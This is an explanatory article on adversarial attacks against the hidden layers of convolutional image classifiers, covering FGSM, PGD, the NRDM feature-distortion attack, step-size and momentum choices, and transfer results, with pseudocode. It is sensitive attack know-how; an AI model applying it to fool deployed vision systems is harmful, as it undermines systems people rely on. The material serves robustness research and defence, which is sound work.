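# Sign-gradient attacks on the hidden layers of convolutional networks

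## Background: feature maps and bounded pixel changes

A sign-gradient attack on a hidden layer changes an image so slightly that a person barely notices, yet greatly changes the values that a neural network computes partway through processing it. The attack is one way to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a machine learning model go wrong. Most ways of making them target the network's final output, but hidden-layer attacks use nearly the same methods to target an intermediate stage of the computation.

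### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A convolutional network is a chain of layers that turns this grid into a list of scores, one for each class it can recognise.

The main component of a convolutional network is the convolutional layer, which holds a set of filters. A filter is a small array of weights, often three pixels wide and three high. It slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is an activation, which is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each filter forms one channel of the layer, and the grid of activations it produces for an image is a feature map, so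 a layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. The next convolutional layer slides its own filters over those maps, so deeper activations depend on larger and more complicated patterns. The notation $F_k(x)$ stands for all the activations of layer $k$ for image $x$.

Convolutional networks usually apply two operations between convolutions, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and pooling. ReLU, defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear operation like this, a stack of any number of convolutions would be equivalent to one large linear operation. Pooling shrinks the feature maps. For example, 2×2 max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each block of four neighbours, which halves the height and width.

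In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a small network of this type on MNIST, a collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by max-pooling, and then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, each of which takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. If the convolutions preserve the size of the grid, the first turns the 784 pixel values into 32 feature maps of 28×28, or 25,088 activations. Pooling reduces these maps to 14×14. The second convolution produces 64 maps of that size, which pooling reduces to 7×7. The fully connected layer follows, and then the network outputs ten scores, one per digit. Every layer between the pixels and the scores is a hidden layer.

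The softmax function converts the scores $z_1,\dots,z_c$ into probabilities that add up to one, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the class with the highest score is the predicted class. Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is, and for classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$:

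$$J(x,y) = -\log p(y\mid x).$$

A probability of 0.9 for the true class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training uses an algorithm called backpropagation to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. These sensitivities form the gradient $\nabla_x J$. Backpropagation works just as well for a quantity computed from $F_k(x)$ as for the loss, which makes hidden-layer attacks possible.

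### The budget

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the clean image $x$. The usual limit on $\delta$ is its L-infinity norm, which is simply the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the budget, and the set of all images within the budget is the L-infinity ball around $x$. This ball is a box, because each pixel value can vary across its own interval independently of the others. With a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because pixel values can't go below 0.

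Many programs rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Papers do not always state which scale they use. Mądry and colleagues give a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 for MNIST. The MNIST budget is much larger, because 0.3 is about 76 on the 0 to 255 scale. Changes that large are tolerable only because the MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white. A budget above 0.5 is meaningless, since an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey.

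Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified a limit of this kind by the precision of the image itself. A file with 8 bits per pixel discards all differences below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer for two images that differ by less than that. In practice budgets run well above this level, and the case for them is that the change still looks like faint noise. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stopped at 16 out of 255 in most of their experiments for that reason. The L-infinity norm is a rough stand-in for human perception, but it is easy to enforce. To clamp an image $x'$ means to cut each of its values back into the allowed interval:

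$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x')_i = \min\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\}.$$

### Attacks on the output

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

Every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards if the opposite does. The size of each gradient entry plays no part, which looks wasteful until one considers the limit. For a small perturbation the loss is approximately linear:

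$$J(x+\delta,y) \approx J(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g=\nabla_x J(x,y).$$

Each term of the sum involves one pixel value, and the budget restricts each pixel value separately, so $g_i\delta_i$ reaches its maximum of $\epsilon|g_i|$ at $\delta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The sign step therefore increases the linearised loss as much as possible under an L-infinity limit. For example, if three pixel values have gradient entries 0.5, −0.02 and 0.1 and the budget is 8, the sign step raises the linearised loss by 8 × 0.62 = 4.96. A step along the gradient itself, scaled until its largest entry reaches 8, raises it by only about 4.17, because it changes the other two pixel values by only 0.32 and 1.6.

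With three pixels the difference is modest, but a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the gains add up. Goodfellow and colleagues described this effect using a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. The sign step shifts the model's output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. Random noise of equal size barely shifts the output, because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. They also tested a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the linear argument is exact. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale.

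For a deep network, the linear approximation holds only near the clean image, so one large step can overshoot. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer. Researchers therefore also report the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes under attack.

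Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones, computing a fresh gradient at each new image and clamping after every step:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big).$$

They named this the basic iterative method (BIM), and others call it iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. They used a step size $\alpha$ of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten at a budget of 8, which is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball. They compared the methods on the Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget had little further effect until about 32. The iterated attack lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48, and its perturbations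 were finer and left the picture recognisable.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, differs from I-FGSM mainly in where it begins. The attacker first draws a random point in the ball:

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the nearest point of the ball, which for a box is the same as clamping. A random start lets an attacker run the attack repeatedly and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the runs ended at quite different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence concerns the cross-entropy loss and may not carry over to objectives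 at a hidden layer.

The name "projected gradient descent" is inaccurate in two ways. The method is ascent, because the attacker increases the loss, as Cevher (2024) notes in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at the Swiss university EPFL. Textbook projected ascent also steps along the gradient itself, whereas practitioners mostly step along its sign. Mądry and colleagues prefer the sign because it makes the step size simpler to choose. Each pixel value moves by $\alpha$ per step, however steep the loss is.

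### Access, transfer and adversarial training

All of these formulas use a gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

A perturbation computed on one network, the source, often transfers to another, the target, that played no part in computing it. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and use the resulting images against a system whose weights are secret. The strength of the effect varies. Mądry and colleagues measured it on a hardened CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images. PGD with seven steps on the network's own gradients reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Perturbations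 from an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those from a copy trained only on clean images reduced it only to 86.0%.

The hardening in question is adversarial training, in which a network trains on perturbed images made afresh as its weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, and the error rate of an MNIST network on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or above. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$:

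$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attack solves the inner maximisation approximately, and ordinary training handles the outer minimisation. A weak inner attack makes a network seem more robust than it is. At larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle only those images and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD images worked better, but the CIFAR-10 network still kept only 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack, whereas the same design reaches 95.2% on clean images if it never trains on perturbed ones. Both the attack and the defence are defined only in terms of the class scores, so the inner maximisation has no term for changes in $F_k$.

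### The objective moves inside the network

Interest in the hidden layers began with *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015), which perturbed one image until its activations at a chosen layer closely matched those of an unrelated guide image. It already limited the perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 10 out of 255, but minimised the distance between activations with L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser, rather than sign steps. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2018) dropped the guide image and used sign steps to push the activations as far as possible from those of the clean image, which requires neither a label nor a target. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack, which weakens the activations that were strong in the clean image and strengthens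 the weak ones, at layers throughout the network.

In each of these methods, the attacker changes pixels within a fixed limit, and only the objective is defined on the network's hidden layers. The term "feature-space attack" also covers methods that edit the activations themselves, such as the one in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020). It passes an image through the first layers of a network, alters the mean and variance of each feature map, and uses a separately trained decoder to turn the result back into an image. Mean and variance correspond roughly to style, such as the vividness of colours, so the image looks natural even though the method sets no limit on pixel changes. The method cut the accuracy of an ImageNet network that had been adversarially trained in pixel space to 1.25%. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier added perturbations directly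 to hidden activations during training, with no decoder and no corresponding image. When the activations had no upper bound, they grew until the perturbations were negligible by comparison.

Other researchers perturb the latent code of an image generator, the internal numbers from which it builds a picture. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to make visible patches, which are then pasted into photographs. Because the patches are visible, a person can describe their features and learn what misleads the classifier. The patches designed to make the classifier label a bee as a fly contained coloured circles. When the researchers pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light beside a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

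## The iteration, step by step

The Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM), which Naseer and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the plainest attack on a hidden layer. It uses one layer and one measure of distance. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \|F_k(x')-F_k(x)\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The attack uses conv3.3, the seventh of thirteen convolutional layers in VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For a 224×224 image, this layer produces 256 feature maps of 56×56, or 802,816 activations, which the attack treats as one long list of numbers.

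The attacker first runs the clean image through the network as far as layer $k$, stores the activations, and adds random noise to the image. Each iteration then runs the current image forward to layer $k$ and measures how far its activations lie from the stored ones. Backpropagation gives the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels, and a sign step and a clamp follow as in I-FGSM. In pseudocode, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

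```
f_clean = F_k(x)                       # once, held constant
x_adv   = clamp(x + noise, x - eps, x + eps)
x_adv   = clamp(x_adv, 0, 1)

repeat T times:
    f_adv = F_k(x_adv)                 # forward pass, stops at layer k
    D     = sum((f_adv - f_clean)^2)   # feature divergence
    g     = gradient of D with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
    x_adv = clamp(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)
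    x_adv = clamp(x_adv, 0, 1)

return x_adv
```

The layers after $k$ play no part, so a step costs less than a step of an output attack on the same network.

### Practical choices

The two clamps at the end of the loop keep the image within the budget and the valid pixel range. Their order does not matter, because the clean value lies inside both intervals. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that together the clamps return the nearest valid image in the ball. Not all published versions apply both clamps at every step. NRDM's pseudocode has only the clamp to the ball. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) runs nearly the same loop on the image encoder of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It clamps to the ball after every step but to the valid range only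 once, at the end. The final image is valid, but the gradients along the way may come from images outside the valid range. For example, a white pixel at 1.0 can rise to 1.03 during the loop, and the last clamp then returns it to 1.0.

Many networks subtract a mean from the pixel values and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. This rescaling belongs inside $F$, after the clamps. For typical ImageNet networks, the standard deviation is about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale, so an attacker who applied a budget of 8/255 to the rescaled values would change each pixel value by at most about 1.8 out of 255.

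The attack needs the network to be in evaluation mode, because batch normalisation and dropout behave differently during training. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each feature map using a mean and a variance. In training mode it computes these from the current batch, so $F_k$ for one image also depends on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode it uses fixed values saved from training, so $F_k$ depends on the one image alone. Evaluation mode also switches off dropout, which randomly silences units during training. In training mode, some of the measured distance would come from changes in the batch or in the silenced units. The original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, but the network that Naseer and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10 has it after every convolution.

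The attacker must also decide whether to read the layer before or after its ReLU. If a unit's value falls from −0.3 to −0.9, reading before the ReLU adds 0.36 to the squared distance, although the next layer receives zero in both cases. Reading after the ReLU adds nothing, but the iteration then gets no gradient from the unit, even when its value is just below zero. Programmers can easily make this choice by accident, because some PyTorch versions of VGG apply the ReLU in place. This overwrites the convolution's output in memory, so code that saves the output without copying it ends up with the values after the ReLU.

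The clean activations must stay fixed throughout the run. Recomputing them from the updated image would compare that image with itself, so the distance would be zero. Computing them once also saves a forward pass per step.

Standard software covers most of this loop. The PGD function in torchattacks, a PyTorch library, defaults to a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255, ten steps and a random start. It expects labels, so a user has to replace its loss with the feature distance. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes a hidden-layer attack, which the notebook *Feature Adversaries Attack in PyTorch* demonstrates on a small MNIST network with a budget of 35/255, a step size of 1/255 and 100 iterations. That attack follows Sabour and colleagues in pulling the activations towards those of a guide image. A user can't run NRDM with it by supplying the clean image as its own guide, because the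 attack minimises the distance, which is already zero.

### Why the iteration needs noise

The noise at the start looks like a detail, but without it the iteration never moves. Write $D(\delta)=\|F_k(x+\delta)-F_k(x)\|_2^2$ and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixel values. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla D(\delta) = 2\,J(x+\delta)^{\top}\big(F_k(x+\delta)-F_k(x)\big).$$

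At the clean image ($\delta=0$), the distance is at its minimum and the bracket is zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero for any network. The sign of zero is zero, so an attack that starts there never changes the image, however many steps it takes.

Output attacks rarely meet this problem, because the cross-entropy loss normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image, so I-FGSM can start there. Attacks with a guide image avoid it too, since the distance to the guide is already large at the start. The problem does arise in TRADES, a well-known defence from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for the clean and the perturbed image. The paper notes that the clean image is a global minimum of this difference, with zero gradient, and adds Gaussian noise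 with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the clean image before the first sign step.

That is about a quarter of one grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. Such faint noise is enough because the sign step discards the gradient's size and only requires its entries to be nonzero. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* instead draws the starting point uniformly from the whole ball. Naseer and colleagues say only that random noise is preferable to a hand-designed transformation, which might bias the attack. Whether the noise is small or large, it determines the direction of the first step.

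NRDM's pseudocode uses the plain distance, while the accompanying text speaks of the mean squared difference. For the sign steps the two are the same. If $\varphi$ is any increasing function with a positive derivative, then

$$\nabla \varphi(D) = \varphi'(D)\,\nabla D,$$

and multiplying every gradient entry by the same positive number changes no sign. Squaring the distance, taking its root or logarithm, or dividing by the number of activations therefore leaves every step unchanged. This holds away from the clean image. At the clean image itself the derivative of the unsquared distance is zero divided by zero, which some software reports as zero and some as "not a number", and the second result ruins the image. It also holds only for a single distance. When an attacker adds up the distances of several layers, squaring each of them changes their relative weights, and some signs can flip.

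A very small gradient entry can also round to exactly zero in computer arithmetic, and then it has no sign. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this with the cross-entropy loss on a defended CIFAR-10 network. Almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD achieved little until they divided the class scores by a constant.

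### An example with two pixels

A network small enough to follow by hand shows what the iteration does after the first push. Let the image have two pixels, $x=(0.5,\,0.5)$, and the layer two activations, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$. For the clean image they are 1.0 and 0.5. With a budget of 0.1 neither can fall to zero, so the ReLUs have no effect, and a perturbation $(d_1,d_2)$ changes the activations by $d_1+d_2$ and $2d_1-d_2$. The squared distance is

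$$D=(d_1+d_2)^2+(2d_1-d_2)^2 = 5d_1^2-2d_1d_2+2d_2^2,$$

and its gradient is $(10d_1-2d_2,\;-2d_1+4d_2)$.

Suppose the step size is 0.05 and the noise is $(0.02,-0.01)$. The gradient is $(0.22,-0.08)$, so the first pixel goes up and the second goes down, to $(0.07,-0.06)$. The gradient has the same signs at the new point, so the next step would lead to $(0.12,-0.11)$, which the clamp returns to the corner $(0.1,-0.1)$. The gradient there points out of the ball, so every later step ends at the same corner.

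Noise of $(0.02,\,0.03)$ gives a gradient of $(0.14,\,0.08)$, and both pixels go up.

| Step | Noise (0.02, −0.01): perturbation | D | Noise (0.02, 0.03): perturbation | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.0026 | (0.02, 0.03) | 0.0026 |
| 1 | (0.07, −0.06) | 0.0401 | (0.07, 0.08) | 0.0261 |
| 2 | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.0900 | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.0500 |

The second run is stuck at 0.05, just over half of what the budget allows. More steps do not help, because the gradient at that corner also points outwards. Both runs start at a distance of 0.0026, so the starting distance cannot be used to predict which one will get stuck.

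Only starting again from different noise can improve the result. In this example, a single run with noise drawn uniformly from the ball has a 32.5% chance of ending at one of the two poorer corners, $(0.1,0.1)$ or $(-0.1,-0.1)$. Running the attack three times and keeping the result with the largest distance reduces that chance to 3.4%.

It is less clear how much restarts matter in a real network. The PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at similar losses wherever they began. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, tested seven defended networks and found that random restarts lowered the accuracy under attack by at most 0.34 percentage points. Both results concern output attacks, which start with a gradient to follow. A hidden-layer attack starts at a minimum of the feature divergence, which can increase in several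 directions, and the initial noise determines which one the attack follows. When the goal is the largest possible feature divergence, it is therefore worth running the attack several times and checking how much the results differ.

### Step size

Unusually, NRDM moves every pixel value by the full budget at every step and relies on the clamp to bring it back within the budget. I-FGSM usually divides the budget evenly across the steps, $\alpha=\epsilon/T$, so a budget of 16 over ten steps gives a step size of 1.6. This is still the standard setting for transfer experiments, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used it in a benchmark of untargeted attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*.

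An image that starts at the clean point can't leave the ball in $T$ steps of $\epsilon/T$, so it doesn't need to be clamped to the ball. But a pixel value that takes even one step backward can't reach the edge. With ten steps, a value that moves forward nine times and back once ends at 80% of the budget. A noisy start makes this worse. If the noise puts a pixel value $\epsilon$ below its clean value and its gradient is positive throughout, the $T$ steps only bring it back to its clean value, still $\epsilon$ short of the upper edge.

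An iterated attack can be weaker than a single step if its steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, against classifiers of network traffic, PGD did less damage than FGSM at a step size of 0.01 and did more only at step sizes of 0.05 or above. Ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.1, a third of a budget of 0.30, whereas FGSM uses the whole budget in one step. The paper attributes the effect to how such data are scaled, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

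PGD normally takes larger steps and uses the clamp to keep the perturbation within the budget. A common step size is a quarter of the budget. This is the default in torchattacks, Doldo and colleagues used it with up to 1,000 steps, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used it with 20. The table compares these settings by how far a pixel value could move in total if the sign of its gradient never changed.

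| Setting | Step size | Steps | Possible travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, untargeted attacks | ε/10 | 10 | 1 ε |
| torchattacks, default | ε/4 | 10 | 2.5 ε |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | ε/4 | 20 | 5 ε |
| *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, strongest level | 0.15 ε | 500 | 75 ε |
| Naseer and colleagues, NRDM | ε | 100 | 100 ε |
| Doldo and colleagues | ε/4 | up to 1,000 | 250 ε |

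A setting below $2\epsilon$ leaves some pixel values unable to cross the ball. Above that, extra travel allows the attack to change its mind about a pixel, and the size of the step determines how finely it can search. Once a pixel value has touched an edge of the ball, steps of $\epsilon/4$ can take it to only nine positions, and NRDM's steps to only three: $-\epsilon$, 0 and $+\epsilon$. (The limits of the valid pixel range can add a few more.)

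Such coarse steps work better than one might expect, and the reason lies in the shape of the squared distance. As long as no ReLU below layer $k$ switches on or off and no pooling maximum moves to another position, the activations are linear in the pixel values and $D$ is convex. A convex function never falls below its tangent:

$$D(\delta')\ \ge\ D(\delta)+\nabla D(\delta)\cdot(\delta'-\delta).$$

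A clamped sign step either moves each pixel value in the direction of its gradient entry or leaves it unchanged, so the last term cannot be negative. Therefore, no step within such a region lowers the distance, whatever its size.

Overshoot begins when units switch, as the two-pixel network shows if the budget rises to 0.4. Start from noise of $(-0.02,\,0.01)$, where the gradient is $(-0.22,\,0.08)$. A full-budget step leads to the corner $(-0.4,\,0.4)$, where the pixel values are 0.1 and 0.9. The first activation is 1.0, as in the clean image, so it contributes no gradient. The second has fallen from 0.5 to zero, and its ReLU blocks the gradient. The iteration therefore stops there, with $D=0.25$. Steps of 0.1 from the same noise also switch the second unit off, but the first activation has by then shifted slightly from its clean value, so it still contributes a gradient. After nine steps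 they reach the corner $(-0.4,-0.4)$, where $D=0.8$. Neither run reaches the best corner, $(0.4,-0.4)$, where $D=1.44$. A complete stop is unlikely in a layer with 800,000 activations, but large steps can still switch off individual units and block their gradients.

Another weakness of fixed steps is that, near a maximum on the boundary of the ball, one sign step can jump past the best point and the next can jump back. In plain PGD each step depends only on the current image, so once an image recurs, the run repeats the same cycle. Doldo and colleagues stopped each run at the first repetition and found exactly the same accuracy under attack as with all 1,000 steps, using up to 96% fewer iterations. The same test works for a feature distance. Since the last image in a cycle need not be the best one, the attacker should also keep the image with the largest distance so far.

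### Shrinking the steps

The standard remedy for jumping back and forth is to reduce the step size during the run. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed for testing defences, starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, enough to carry any pixel value from one edge of the ball to the other. It checks progress at fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was unchanged at that checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far. These rules don't depend on class scores, so the attacker can use them unchanged with a feature distance.

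On 43 defended networks, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six fixed-step versions 32 times. The average gain was small: accuracy under attack was 54.00%, against 54.84% for PGD with momentum and steps of $\epsilon/4$, the fixed-step version that most often did best. Doldo and colleagues later found fixed steps of $\epsilon/4$ stronger than Auto-PGD on five of seven networks, in one case by 11 percentage points. Such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the earlier averages and may be partly due to the implementation. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect much from a step-size schedule when the attacker has full access to the network and can run hundreds of steps.

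Other schedules are simpler. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws the step size at random and gets better results than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with no extra computation. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (2025) attacks networks that enlarge images, and uses steps of $\epsilon/t$ at iteration $t$ because equal steps of $\epsilon/T$ did poorly. Ten such shrinking steps can move a pixel value by up to $2.9\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$, so the improvement may be due to the greater total distance as much as to the shrinking step size.

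Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attribute the problem to the sign function. Moving a pixel value by $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ is the same as multiplying its gradient entry $g_i$ by a step size of $\alpha/|g_i|$ and moving it by the result. This effective step size grows as the gradient shrinks near a maximum, but the usual convergence proofs require it to decrease. Their method gives each pixel value its own step size that never increases. For perturbations computed with ten steps on ResNet-50, it raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%.

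The method also has a convergence proof, which assumes that the loss is concave within the ball, meaning it curves downwards like a hilltop. The squared feature distance curves upwards around the clean image, so the proof does not cover hidden-layer attacks. The practical gain may still carry over to them, but that would need a separate test.

### Momentum and the number of steps

Momentum steadies the direction instead of the step size. The method MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along its sign. With a feature distance as the objective it reads

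$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla D(x_t)}{\|\nabla D(x_t)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. With $\mu=1$, the usual choice, all past gradients count equally. Suppose that a pixel value's scaled gradient entries over three steps are 3, 3 and −1. I-FGSM goes back at the third step, but MI-FGSM continues forward because the sum is still 5. The division by the 1-norm also cancels any rescaling of the distance, so squaring makes no difference here either.

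For output attacks, momentum matters most when the perturbation has to transfer. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and tried them on Inception-v3:

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 (source) | Success on Inception-v3 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 32.8% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 17.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 37.4% |

Iterating without momentum nearly always fools the source network but fools the target less often than a single step does. More iterations can lower the success rate on the target further. Between the same two networks, Tao, Dai and colleagues saw the success rate of I-FGSM fall from 37.1% with two iterations to 15.5% with twenty. They attribute the drop to step sizes that do not decay. But poor optimisation can't fully explain it, since I-FGSM optimises very well on the source network.

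Naseer and colleagues offered a different explanation. They computed perturbations on Inception-v3 and tried them on the related network Inception-v4. With more steps of I-FGSM, the feature divergence shrank and Inception-v4's accuracy recovered, whereas with MI-FGSM the divergence persisted. They concluded that I-FGSM overfits, finding changes that exploit the source network's decision boundary but barely disturb its features. This led them to NRDM, which maximises feature changes directly because large ones seemed to transfer better.

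One of their results fits this account. When the source is VGG-16 and the target is Inception-v3, adding momentum to I-FGSM cuts the target's accuracy from 69.4% to 16.9%. Adding momentum to NRDM, together with random resizing and padding of the image, cuts accuracy only from 5.1% to 4.9%. On the seven other targets, the change is at most 1.3 percentage points, and accuracy sometimes rises. NRDM already seems to have most of the benefit that momentum brings to an output attack.

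### NRDM's results

For their main experiment, Naseer and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They computed perturbations on VGG-16 with a budget of 16 and 100 steps, then tested them on eight other networks. The table gives the accuracy after the attack, in per cent. DIM is MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding of the image.

| Target network | Clean images | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM | NRDM |
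|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3 | 69.4 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 97.7 | 75.3 | 18.7 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1 | 79.5 | 24.9 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 26.1 | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| VGG-19 | 85.5 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 94.3 | 82.2 | 38.8 | 31.6 | 27.7 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained | 90.2 | 80.9 | 42.5 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
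| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 96.9 | 91.5 | 64.2 | 56.3 | 75.3 |

NRDM was the strongest attack on every ordinarily trained network except VGG-19, which is closely related to the source network. It was clearly weaker than MI-FGSM and DIM on the two networks with ensemble adversarial training, which train on perturbed images made using other networks. The paper suggests that MI-FGSM and DIM benefit from information about the decision boundary, which NRDM never uses. Fast Feature Fool, an earlier hidden-layer attack, did far worse, leaving Inception-v3 at 61.7% accuracy. It trains a single perturbation for all images instead of fitting one to each.

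The comparison was unequal because NRDM ran for 100 steps, while the iterated output attacks ran for ten with a step size of 1.6. Naseer and colleagues justified this with a plot of accuracy against the number of steps, in which MI-FGSM and DIM reached full strength within ten steps, I-FGSM became weaker, and NRDM kept improving. They argue that NRDM does not overfit because it measures the distance from the clean image's features. The plot is a fair reason for not giving the other attacks more steps, at least for the pair it covers, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. But NRDM's best figures still took ten times as many gradient computations. Wang and colleagues warn that unequal comparisons are common in this field, and found that some published methods fail to beat established baselines under identical settings.

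The choice of source network also explains part of the success. MI-FGSM reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 43.5% when the source was ResNet-152, but to 16.9% when it was VGG-16. Naseer and colleagues report that VGG networks suit NRDM especially well, and that Inception and ResNet networks do not produce enough distortion within the budget.

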